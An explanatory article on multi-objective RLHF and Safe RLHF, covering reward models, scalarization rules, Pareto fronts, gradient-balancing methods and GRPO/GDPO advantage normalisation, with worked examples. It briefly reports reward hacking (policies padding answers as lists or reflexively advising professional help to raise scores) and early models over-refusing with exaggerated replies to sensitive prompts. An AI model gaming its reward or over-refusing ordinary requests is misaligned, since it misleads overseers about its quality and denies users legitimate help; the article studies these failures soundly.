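# Multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback and Safe RLHF

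## What is multi-objective RLHF, and why use more than one reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model's behaviour after its first training on large amounts of text. People compare the model's answers, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they would pick, and the language model then trains to produce answers that score highly. Ordinary RLHF gives each answer a single score. Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) uses separate reward models to score qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy. Safe RLHF, a variant from 2023, raises the helpfulness score while keeping a separate harmfulness score below a limit.

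### Ordinary RLHF in three steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known account of the recipe. It describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model that only continued text, to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT.

Their first step was supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. One copy of the resulting model becomes the policy, which is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Another copy stays frozen as the reference model.

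In the second step the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs. A reward model reads a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects these numbers to human choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

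When two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 raises this to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so the scale has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues had to set one by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. These scores rank responses but don't show whether any of them is acceptable.

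The third step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes responses like it more or less probable. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and over the policy's own responses, is

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β is the price of moving. If the policy has made some response ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, that response forfeits about 2.3β of its reward. The penalty exists because the reward model learned from a limited range of responses. Far outside that range its scores become unreliable, and the policy can collect reward without improving what people wanted, a failure that researchers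 call reward hacking. Practice varies a good deal on how much to charge. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's counterpart to the OpenAI work, set β at 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped the penalty altogether.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

A score of 2 may be bad for an easy prompt and excellent for a hard one, so raw scores are a poor guide for updating the model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in both of these early systems, therefore trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward from the prompt and the text written so far. The advantage of a rollout (a response sampled from the current policy) is, roughly, the reward it earned beyond that prediction. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability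 of those with a negative one. It also sets a band around each token's old probability and stops pushing a token once its probability has left the band in the direction the advantage favours. This limits how much one batch of lucky scores can change the model.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage as its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.9, which gives advantages of roughly −1.1, −0.5, 0 and +1.6. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, that if all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and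 the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on stored pairs of responses, without rollouts or a separate reward model. It uses a classification loss to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. In theory, DPO has the same optimum as the reward-minus-KL objective above.

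PPO and GRPO are online methods, because the policy keeps producing new responses as it changes and learns from their scores. DPO is usually offline, because it trains on a fixed dataset of response pairs that another model may have written. In early work, Bai and colleagues use "online" for a roughly weekly cycle in which crowdworkers judged the latest models and the team trained new reward models and policies on the enlarged data. They note that this is not the conventional sense.

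### Why one score can fail

Suppose a user asks how to switch off the burglar alarm in a neighbour's house. Response A gives clear instructions, while response B declines and explains why. A is more helpful and B is safer, so an annotator who can record only one preference has to decide which quality counts. The dataset records the choice but not the reason for it. If ten annotators split evenly, the Bradley-Terry formula assigns the two responses the same score, as it would for two equally good summaries of a news article. The reward model therefore cannot distinguish a sharp conflict between objectives from a case where annotators have no preference.

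Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat this as a flaw in the theory of choice behind the formula, which assumes that a rational person can always rank two options or call them equal. They add a fourth answer, "incomparable", for pairs in which each option wins on some objective. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model of choice that includes this answer and behaves sensibly at the extremes has a convex loss, so fitting is no longer guaranteed to find the best solution. Most applied work takes the simpler approach of asking annotators a separate question for each objective.

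InstructGPT shows how much the hidden ordering of objectives can matter. During training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user, even when a request was potentially harmful. For the final evaluation, they told labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness, which mattered most to the researchers. They left reconciling the two sets of priorities for later work. Asking separate questions about helpfulness and safety means annotators don't have to rank them, and the answers also seem slightly more consistent. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single label.

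The clearest early measurement of the conflict came from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who collected separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness. The first versions held 44,000 and 42,000 comparisons respectively. For the harmlessness set, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two responses. A reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about the other objective would have scored near chance, so training on one objective had taught the model to favour responses that tended to be worse on the other.

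Yet the same paper contains the best argument against using more than one reward model. A single reward model trained on a mixture of both datasets learned to favour help when appropriate and polite refusal otherwise, and larger models handled different mixture proportions better. Anthropic used that model's score for reinforcement learning, and the system worked reasonably well.

The single reward model gave no direct control over the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Many of the earlier policies gave exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as urging therapy on users who expressed slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, and they partly corrected this by raising the share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. With two scores, a developer can adjust the balance by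 changing a weight instead of the data. A second reward model would not have fixed every problem, because the crowdworkers had always picked the worse response to a harmful request, so the data held no examples of a skilful reply after the first turn of a conversation.

In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), models trained with separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels clearly outperformed models trained with a single preference label. However, the first group also used Safe RLHF's constrained algorithm, while the second used ordinary RLHF, so the separate labels may explain only part of the difference.

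### Fine-Grained RLHF

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) further developed the use of separate reward models for language. Wu and colleagues trained T5-large, a model with under a billion parameters, to write paragraph-length answers to questions using supplied passages. Annotators marked the errors in each response instead of ranking whole responses; both methods took about six minutes per question. Wu and colleagues then trained three reward models, for relevance, factuality and completeness. The relevance model gives each sub-sentence −1 if it predicts irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text there, and +1 otherwise. The factuality model judges each sentence against the supplied passages, and the completeness model gives the whole response a single score. During PPO training, the policy receives each score, multiplied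 by that model's weight, at the last token of the segment it covers, minus the usual KL penalty.

On 200 test questions, human judges found fewer factual errors and fewer irrelevant passages in the fine-grained model's answers than in those of a model trained with one overall preference score. On completeness, the fine-grained model won 19.5% of the comparisons, lost 9.5% and tied the rest. On overall quality, which the single-score model was trained to improve, the fine-grained model won 30.5% and lost 24.5%. These margins are modest, perhaps partly because overall quality is hard to predict. The single-score reward model picked the response that annotators preferred only 57.2% of the time, while the completeness reward model reached 70.9% on its own narrower comparisons.

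The experiment changed both the number of objectives and the frequency of the rewards. A second experiment in the same paper suggests that frequency matters a good deal by itself. Its only objective was to avoid toxic text, and scoring each sentence instead of the whole output lowered the toxicity score from 0.130 to 0.081. There is stronger evidence for using several objectives in the question-answering task, where Wu and colleagues tested the effect of removing one of the three reward models. Each reward had limited a behavior that the others encouraged. Without the relevance model, responses grew about three quarters longer and copied large amounts of the passages. Without the factuality model, they became short and direct, and the policy invented much of their content.

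### One good balance, or a choice of balances

Multi-objective RLHF has two aims, and a method that suits one may be wasteful for the other. One aim is to train a single model that balances the objectives well. Wang and colleagues describe how DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, finished training with a round of GRPO that combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with reward models for helpfulness and safety. Safe RLHF has the same aim. The developer sets the limit on harm, and every user gets the resulting model.

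Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* for the other aim, a family of models for users who want different balances between objectives. They argue that a single reward model represents the average labeller, and that people differ too much for one average to satisfy them all. This is persuasive for qualities such as length or detail, but weaker for harmlessness, because a user who would set its weight to zero may well be someone the safety training was meant to stop.

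Zhou and colleagues describe such a family using a preference vector w, a list of weights, one for each objective, that add up to 1. With helpfulness listed first and harmlessness second, w = (0.8, 0.2) specifies a policy that maximises 0.8 times the helpfulness reward plus 0.2 times the harmlessness reward, minus the KL penalty. Different vectors specify different policies. The ideal result is the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

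The question-answering results of Wu and colleagues give a small example with two axes, relevance and completeness. They trained three versions of their model with relevance weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, keeping the factuality weight at 0.5 and the completeness weight at 0.3. The weights add up to 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and dividing both the weights and β by that sum turns each set into a preference vector without changing the best policy. Relevance here is the share of sub-sentences that the reward model classifies as error-free, and completeness is an average reward score.

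| Model | Relevance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Three rewards, relevance weight 0.4 | 0.637 | −0.231 |
| Three rewards, relevance weight 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.139 |
| Three rewards, relevance weight 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.241 |
| RLHF with one preference score | 0.482 | 0.101 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.513 | −0.053 |

The model with weight 0.3 beats the single-score model on both relevance and completeness. It ties with the supervised model on relevance and beats it on completeness, so neither the single-score model nor the supervised model can lie on the front. None of the three weighted models beats another in this way, because every gain in relevance comes with a loss in completeness, so the choice between them depends on what the user wants. These three are only the best of the five models in the table. Some policy that nobody trained might beat all of them, which is why Zhou and colleagues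 distinguish the empirical front that training produces from the true one.

The scores also come from the same reward models used to train the three policies, so they could overstate how well those policies perform. To check, Wu and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen examples, and in 24 of them the responses shifted with the weights as the scores indicated.

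## How are several reward models combined into one score?

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each response, so a developer with several reward models needs a rule that turns their scores into one. Any such rule is a scalarization. Most multi-objective RLHF uses linear scalarization, the sum of the rewards weighted by the preference vector. Zhou and colleagues write the training objective as

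maximise E[ w·r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where w·r(x, y) is short for w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) and so on, one term for each reward model.

### The best policy for a given set of weights

This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

Σ_y π(y|x) [ w·r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Define a new distribution over responses:

π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( w·r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

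Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives w·r(x, y) = β log( π_w(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). Putting this into the quantity above turns it into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_w)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π_w is the unique best policy. Computing Z(x) is infeasible in practice because the sum runs over every possible text, so PPO and similar algorithms approach π_w by sampling instead. The formula still shows the target of training, and a small example is easy to work out by hand.

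Suppose a risky prompt has only three possible responses, and β = 1. The last three columns of the table give the probability of each response under the best policy.

| Response | Reference probability | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equal weights | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Equal weights, harmlessness × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full answer | 0.50 | 2 | −2 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.0004 |
| B: safe partial answer | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
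| C: refusal | 0.20 | −1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

With equal weights of 0.5, the combined scores of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 1.65. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 0.50, 0.82 and 0.33, and dividing by the total of 1.65 gives the policy in the table. The safe partial answer becomes the most likely response. Weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness favour the full answer instead.

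In the last column the weights are equal again, but every harmlessness score is five times as large. The policy now refuses three times out of four and almost never gives the full answer. A weight is therefore meaningful only once the developer has fixed the scale of the reward it multiplies.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the spread of a reward model's scores reflects how reliably annotators agree, not how much the difference between responses matters to them. If annotators agree more easily on which response is safer than on which is more helpful, the harmlessness scores will spread more widely, and equal weights will favour harmlessness even if nobody chose that. Developers often rescale each reward to a common spread before adding them, although doing this within GRPO groups creates other problems.

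With a weighted sum, the zero point of each reward does not affect the optimal policy. Adding 3 to every harmlessness score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division by Z(x). Under most other combination rules, shifting a reward's zero point can change the policy.

### Minimum rules, switches and transformed rewards

The formula for the best policy keeps the same form if a developer replaces w·r with another function of the scores. The simplest alternative scores each response by its worst reward, so a high score on one objective can no longer make up for a low score on the other. In the example, A gets −2, B gets 1 and C gets −1, so the best policy gives B with probability 0.85.

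The minimum rule assumes that a harmlessness score of 1 is as good as a helpfulness score of 1, but ordinary reward models provide no basis for this. Adding 3 to every harmlessness score doesn't change the reward model's predictions about human choices, but it changes the three minimums to 1, 1 and −1 and raises the probability of the full, unsafe answer from 0.07 to 0.60. Anyone using the minimum rule therefore has to choose a zero point for each objective first.

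According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained Llama 2-Chat using the score from either a safety reward model or a helpfulness reward model. It used the safety score if the prompt had been tagged as one that might draw out unsafe responses, or if the safety score, which ran from 0 to 1, was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below this threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. Meta then converted the scores from the 0-to-1 scale to an unbounded one and standardised their mean and spread, partly to balance them against the KL penalty.

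The switch is based on the assumption that only one quality matters at a time. In the example, only harmlessness counts on a tagged prompt, so the refusal gets a probability of 0.63 and the safe partial answer gets 0.35 (leaving out the standardisation). On an untagged prompt, A's harmlessness of −2 converts to 0.12, which is below the threshold, so A keeps its safety score while B and C get their helpfulness scores. The partial answer then has a probability of 0.85. A tag that someone attached before training therefore determines whether the policy learns to refuse or to give partial help. At the threshold, a tiny change in safety can also replace a very low score with a very high one.

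Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a rule from an explicit goal. They call a response good on some objective if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. Subtracting r_ref also removes the arbitrary zero. The goal is a policy that reweights the original model's responses by the probability that they are good on every objective. If judgements on the different objectives are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, this probability is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

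u(x, y) = Σ_i log σ( r_i(x, y) − r_i,ref(x) )

Comparing this with the closed-form optimum shows that u is the reward to train on. The function log σ rises almost linearly when a response is worse than the reference and flattens when it is better, so extra reward adds little once a response is good enough.

In the paper's example, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both objectives. Another beats it 45% of the time on one objective and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, but after the transformation, training favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8. The rule also reduces the problem of scale. In the A, B, C example with both references at zero, it gives the refusal a probability of 0.18. Multiplying the harmlessness score by 5 raises this only to 0.20, because no amount of harmlessness can make up for an unhelpful response.

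The method assumes that judgements of helpfulness and safety are independent, which may not hold. An annotator who finds a response dangerous may well mark it down for helpfulness too. The method also still requires someone to choose a trade-off. Wang and colleagues add the transformed rewards without weights, but the choice of reference has a similar effect. A lower reference for one objective makes its reward flatten sooner, so training shifts towards the other.

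To test the rule, they trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The baseline was a weighted sum using the best of nine weights. A response won if it beat the starting model's median on both objectives, as judged by a larger reward model not used in training. The transformed rewards won more often at every distance from the starting model. There is little reward hacking close to the starting model, so the advantage there probably comes from how the rule combines the objectives. The gap grew much wider further away because the raw rewards suffered from reward hacking. Policies trained on one raw reward at a time used shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists to look helpful or advising users to consult a professional to look harmless, and the transformation made both less common. The result is persuasive but limited, because the test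 required success on both objectives, which is what the rule was designed to achieve.

### Does the choice of rule matter in practice?

Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, compared seven scalarization functions and found almost no difference between them. This system, MORLAIF, replaces human annotators with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that judged pairs of responses separately on each of twelve principles, such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). A separate preference model learned each principle. Besides the weighted sum and the minimum, Williams tried:

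- a soft minimum, which gives low scores more weight without ignoring the rest;
- the lower third of the scores;
- the median;
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the scores;
- the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the twelfth root.

Williams first tested how well the combined scores predicted the human choices in Anthropic's dataset. Every rule tested did better than a single preference model, and the rules did about equally well. (The test left out the disagreement penalty, which Williams meant to affect the size of training updates.) Williams then trained GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, with each rule and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the results. Every rule again beat the single-model baseline, and the differences between rules were indistinguishable from noise. Crowdworkers also preferred a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with separate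 principles to one trained with a single preference model, by a large margin.

This result is compatible with that of Wang and colleagues, because they studied two conflicting objectives and counted only joint success, whereas Williams measured overall preference across twelve. Several of Williams's principles are strongly correlated, so a response that is relevant, understandable and factual will score well whether the rule uses the average, the median or the minimum. The rules give different results when one score is high and another low, as with the full answer and the refusal in the example. It seems reasonable to conclude that splitting the objectives can help under almost any rule, and that the choice of rule matters mainly when the objectives conflict.

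The weighted sum, one of the rules in Williams's set, lets a developer see and change the weight on each objective, a practical advantage that accuracy does not measure. Fitting the weights to human choices gave sycophancy a negative weight because people had preferred the more sycophantic responses. A developer can set that weight to zero, which slightly reduces agreement with the dataset.

### Do weighted sums miss good trade-offs?

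A more basic objection is that no set of weights can reach some good policies. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that linear scalarization is inherently limited in finding balanced solutions on the Pareto front, citing *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* by Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023).

In the running example, suppose a vaguer partial answer, D, replaces B and scores 0.2 on helpfulness and −0.2 on harmlessness. Neither the full answer, A, nor the refusal, C, beats D on both objectives. But if there is no KL penalty and the policy picks the response with the highest weighted score, it never picks D. With weight w on helpfulness, A scores 4w − 2, C scores 2 − 3w and D scores 0.4w − 0.2, so for every w between 0 and 1, at least one of A and C scores higher than D. This happens because D lies below the straight line between A and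 C on a graph of the two objectives.

However, a policy is a probability distribution over responses, so it can mix them. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness on average, which beats D on both. D is therefore not on the Pareto front when mixtures are included, and the weighted sum correctly excludes it.

The same argument works in general. The expected reward on objective i is

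J_i(π) = E_x [ Σ_y π(y|x) r_i(x, y) ]

which is linear in the probabilities π(y|x). If one policy earns the reward vector J and another earns J′, mixing their probabilities half and half earns exactly the midpoint between the two. The set of achievable reward vectors therefore contains the straight line between any two of its points, which is what it means for a set to be convex. A convex set has no dents, and every point on its Pareto front maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights. The KL penalty does not bring the dents back, because the divergence of a mixture is never more than the average divergence of its parts. Lu, Herman and Yu treated convexity and Pareto optimality for reinforcement learning more generally in a paper of 2023.

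So the objection fails for expected rewards over all possible policies. But real training uses one network of limited size, and Hu and colleagues' result applies to that case. They analysed linear networks in which several prediction tasks share one layer. If the network is wide enough, the tasks do not compete, and the front shrinks to a single point that any weights will reach. They note that the same holds for sufficiently wide non-linear networks. Their study concentrates on the case where the difficulty arises, when the shared layer is too narrow to serve every task.

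This setting is quite different from RLHF. A language model with billions of parameters trained on two rewards has ample width in their sense, and more width would not remove the conflict between the rewards, since the full answer is dangerous however large the model is. But in RLHF too, averaging the parameters of two networks is not the same as averaging their probabilities, so the policies that one fixed network can represent need not form a convex set. A developer can get around this by keeping two trained models and sending each request to one of them at random, though this requires storing both.

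Flat stretches of the front cause a more practical problem. If the only responses are A and C, the front without a KL penalty is the straight line between them. Every point on that line is optimal at w = 4/7, and at any other weight the best policy always gives A or always gives C. The KL penalty curves the line, but a smaller β curves it less. At β = 1, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.56 to 0.58 raises the probability of A from 70% to 73%. At β = 0.01, the same change raises it from under 0.1% to 99.9%. Some weights between 0.56 and 0.58 still produce intermediate policies at β = 0.01, but a developer who tries only 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 will miss them.

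Averages can also be the wrong measure. Under the half-and-half mixture, half of users get dangerous instructions and the other half get a refusal. A developer might well prefer D, which gives everyone the same mediocre answer. The minimum rule can express this preference, but only if it is applied to each response before averaging, which gives D a score of −0.2 and the mixture −1.5. If the scores are averaged first, D still gets −0.2 but the mixture gets 0 and ranks higher. A weighted sum gives the same result in either order, so no choice of weights can capture a dislike of uneven results. Of the three remaining concerns, this one seems the most important for safety, because a good average does not help the person who received the bad response.

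### Updates that help every objective

Gradient-balancing methods combine the updates from each reward rather than the rewards themselves. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that objective fastest. For example, a model with two parameters might have a helpfulness gradient of (4, 0) and a harmlessness gradient of (−1, 1), which average to (1.5, 0.5). A small step changes each objective in proportion to the dot product of the step with that objective's gradient. For a step along the average, the dot product is 6 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, so the update makes the model more helpful but less safe.

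Jean-Antoine Désidéri's multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients as its update direction. Here the weights are 0.23 and 0.77, the direction is (0.15, 0.77), and both objectives gain 0.62. If this average is nonzero, a small enough step along it improves every objective. If it is zero, no such direction exists, and the policy is Pareto stationary. Every policy on the Pareto front is Pareto stationary, but a stationary policy need not be on the front.

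Li and colleagues object that MGDA gives every objective the same gain. An objective close to its best value has a small gradient, which limits how much the others can improve, even if they have more room to do so. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p before finding the shortest average. With p = 1 in the example, helpfulness gains 0.59 and harmlessness 0.21, in proportion to the lengths of their gradients. Ignoring the KL penalty, setting p = 1 also stops the arbitrary scale of the rewards from affecting the direction of the update. Multiplying a reward by 5 makes its gradient five times as long, and dividing by the length undoes this.

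A variant called P-GAPO lets users choose the balance between objectives. It scales the gradients to equal length, multiplies each by the user's weight, and adds them. The resulting update is no longer guaranteed to improve every objective. In the example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 produce an update that lowers harmlessness.

Li and colleagues trained the open model Mistral-7B with the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF*. To save memory, they computed the balance from the gradients of the last layer only. The table gives the average scores on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. Higher scores are better on both objectives.

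| Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24% |
| PPO on helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.88% |
| PPO on harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.48% |
| Safe RLHF (weight adapts to a constraint) | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.35% |
| Fast RL (weights adapt during training) | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.79% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.64% |
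| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.82% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.19% |

Both versions of GAPO scored higher than Safe RLHF, Fast RL and MGDA on both objectives. These scores come from the same models that supplied the training rewards, so reward hacking could inflate them. As a check, GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of the supervised model, using 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness. GAPO with p = 1 again did better than Safe RLHF. It also clearly beat GAPO with p = 2, although the reward models had scored the two about equally.

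The table omits the fixed weighted sum, the method GAPO is meant to improve on. Li and colleagues compared it with P-GAPO separately, using matching weights. P-GAPO was mostly better at the balanced weights of 0.4 and 0.6, while the weighted sum was slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. This result is useful in practice, but it does not show that the weighted sum cannot reach the balanced policies. The same weights represent different trade-offs in the two methods, since only P-GAPO corrects for gradient length, and testing a handful of weights leaves most of each front unexplored.

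*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) aims to reduce the computation needed for gradient balancing. Comparing full gradients means handling billions of numbers for every objective. But for a single response, each objective's gradient is the same vector multiplied by a different number, the advantage on that objective. The paper's method, PAMA, therefore finds the weighted average of the advantages that is closest to zero, which takes almost no computation. If a response has advantages of 0.6 and 0.2, PAMA uses 0.2. If one advantage is positive and the other negative, it uses zero and the policy learns nothing from that response. PAMA also sets negative advantages to zero from the start, so it never trains the policy to make a bad response less likely. In effect, PAMA uses the smallest advantage, so the policy learns only from responses that are better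 than expected on every objective.

He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point. The proof is weaker evidence about the original rewards than it may appear, because it covers the altered objectives, which have no negative advantages, and treats each objective as having one advantage when a real batch has many.

In experiments, PAMA trained GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, to write film reviews that were both positive and long. PAMA's average sentiment reward was 2.32, compared with 1.62 for a fixed weighted sum and 1.47 for a less computationally demanding form of MGDA. Its length reward was also the highest, at 1.42 compared with 1.23 and 1.19. These goals hardly conflict, since a review can easily be both positive and long.

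The larger test used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and rewarded harmless responses that were as long as possible.

| Method | Harmlessness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 |
| Fixed weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| MGDA, cheaper form | −0.28 | 9.08 |

He and Maghsudi's results do not support their claim that PAMA optimises both objectives effectively here. PAMA has the best harmlessness score but the worst length score. The three methods rank in opposite order on the two objectives, so none beats another on both, and they may be three points along one trade-off. He and Maghsudi report the weighted sum at only one setting and trained each method only once, so a different weight or random seed might have closed the gap between the methods.

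## What goes wrong when several rewards are added up during training?

A weighted sum of rewards can train the policy badly even when it describes the right goal. The training algorithm works from a small sample of rollouts, and GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. With several rewards, this rescaling can hide which reward a response earned and can give a minor reward as much influence on training as the main one.

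### What GRPO loses when it normalises a sum

Suppose GRPO samples G rollouts for a prompt and R_j is the sum of all the rewards for rollout j. The advantage of that rollout is

A_j = ( R_j − mean(R_1, …, R_G) ) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

In January 2026 a team at NVIDIA showed what this formula discards. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, take the smallest possible case, two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards. Let one reward be for a correct answer and the other for a short one. If the first rollout earns neither and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second rollout earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 1.41, and the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. (These standard deviations divide by one less than the number of rollouts.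 Dividing by the number of rollouts gives −1 and +1 in both cases.)

Liu and colleagues argue that earning both rewards should produce a stronger signal than earning one. In this example GRPO still prefers the right rollout, and what it loses is how much this prompt should count compared with others in the batch. A larger group can lose more than that:

| Rollout | Correct | Short | Total | GRPO advantage | Each reward normalised, then added |
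|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GRPO encourages the long correct answer and the two short wrong ones equally, because it uses only their totals.

Exact ties are rarer when reward models give continuous scores, but the problem remains. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained image-captioning models on three continuous scores, for accuracy, coverage and language quality. They prove that when the other rollouts are fixed, a caption's GRPO advantage depends only on its total score. An accurate caption that leaves out half the picture can therefore get the same advantage as a complete one with many errors.

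### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, changes the order of operations:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Add the results for each rollout, multiplying each by its weight if the rewards have different weights.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch and divide by their standard deviation.

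In the two-rollout example with totals of 0 and 1, only one reward varies. It contributes −0.71 and +0.71, and the tied reward contributes nothing. With totals of 0 and 2, both rewards vary, so the sums are −1.41 and +1.41. If the batch held only these two groups, the third step would turn the values into ±0.55 and ±1.10, so the rollout that earned both rewards would still get twice the advantage of the rollout that earned one.

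The last column of the table shows the first two steps for four rollouts. The correct answer now gets the highest advantage because dividing by the standard deviation gives more credit for a rarer success. Only one of the four rollouts was correct, while two were short. This helps when the most important objective is also the hardest. If most rollouts were correct and few were short, shortness would get more credit than correctness.

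GDPO doesn't recover every distinction that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues describe three rollouts in which the first two earn only one reward and the third earns only the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but that is true only before the advantages for the two rewards are added together. The first two rollouts each get +0.58 for one reward and −0.58 for the other, while the third gets −1.15 and +1.15. With equal weights, all three sums are zero.

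An earlier method, MO-GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues published in 2025, already used the first two steps. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, write its advantage as

A_j = Σ_k ( r_kj − mean_k ) / std_k

where r_kj is reward k for rollout j, and the mean and standard deviation cover that reward within the group. GDPO's third step is a smaller change than it looks. Every group's sums already average zero, so the step only divides the whole batch by one positive number. The two methods therefore prefer the same responses and differ in the size of the update. This can still matter, since Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed to converge without the third step.

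### How well GDPO works

Liu and colleagues first trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, to call software tools. One reward checked the format of the output and the other compared the tool calls with the correct ones. On the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use, the smaller model averaged 32.81% accuracy over five training runs with GDPO and 30.18% with GRPO. Its output had the correct format 80.66% of the time with GDPO and 76.33% with GRPO. The larger model also did better with GDPO, by 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

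They also tried a simpler fix, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. This distinguishes a group with reward totals of 0 and 1 from a group with totals of 0 and 2, but it still uses only the totals. Accuracy was 29.26%, and the model never learned the format.

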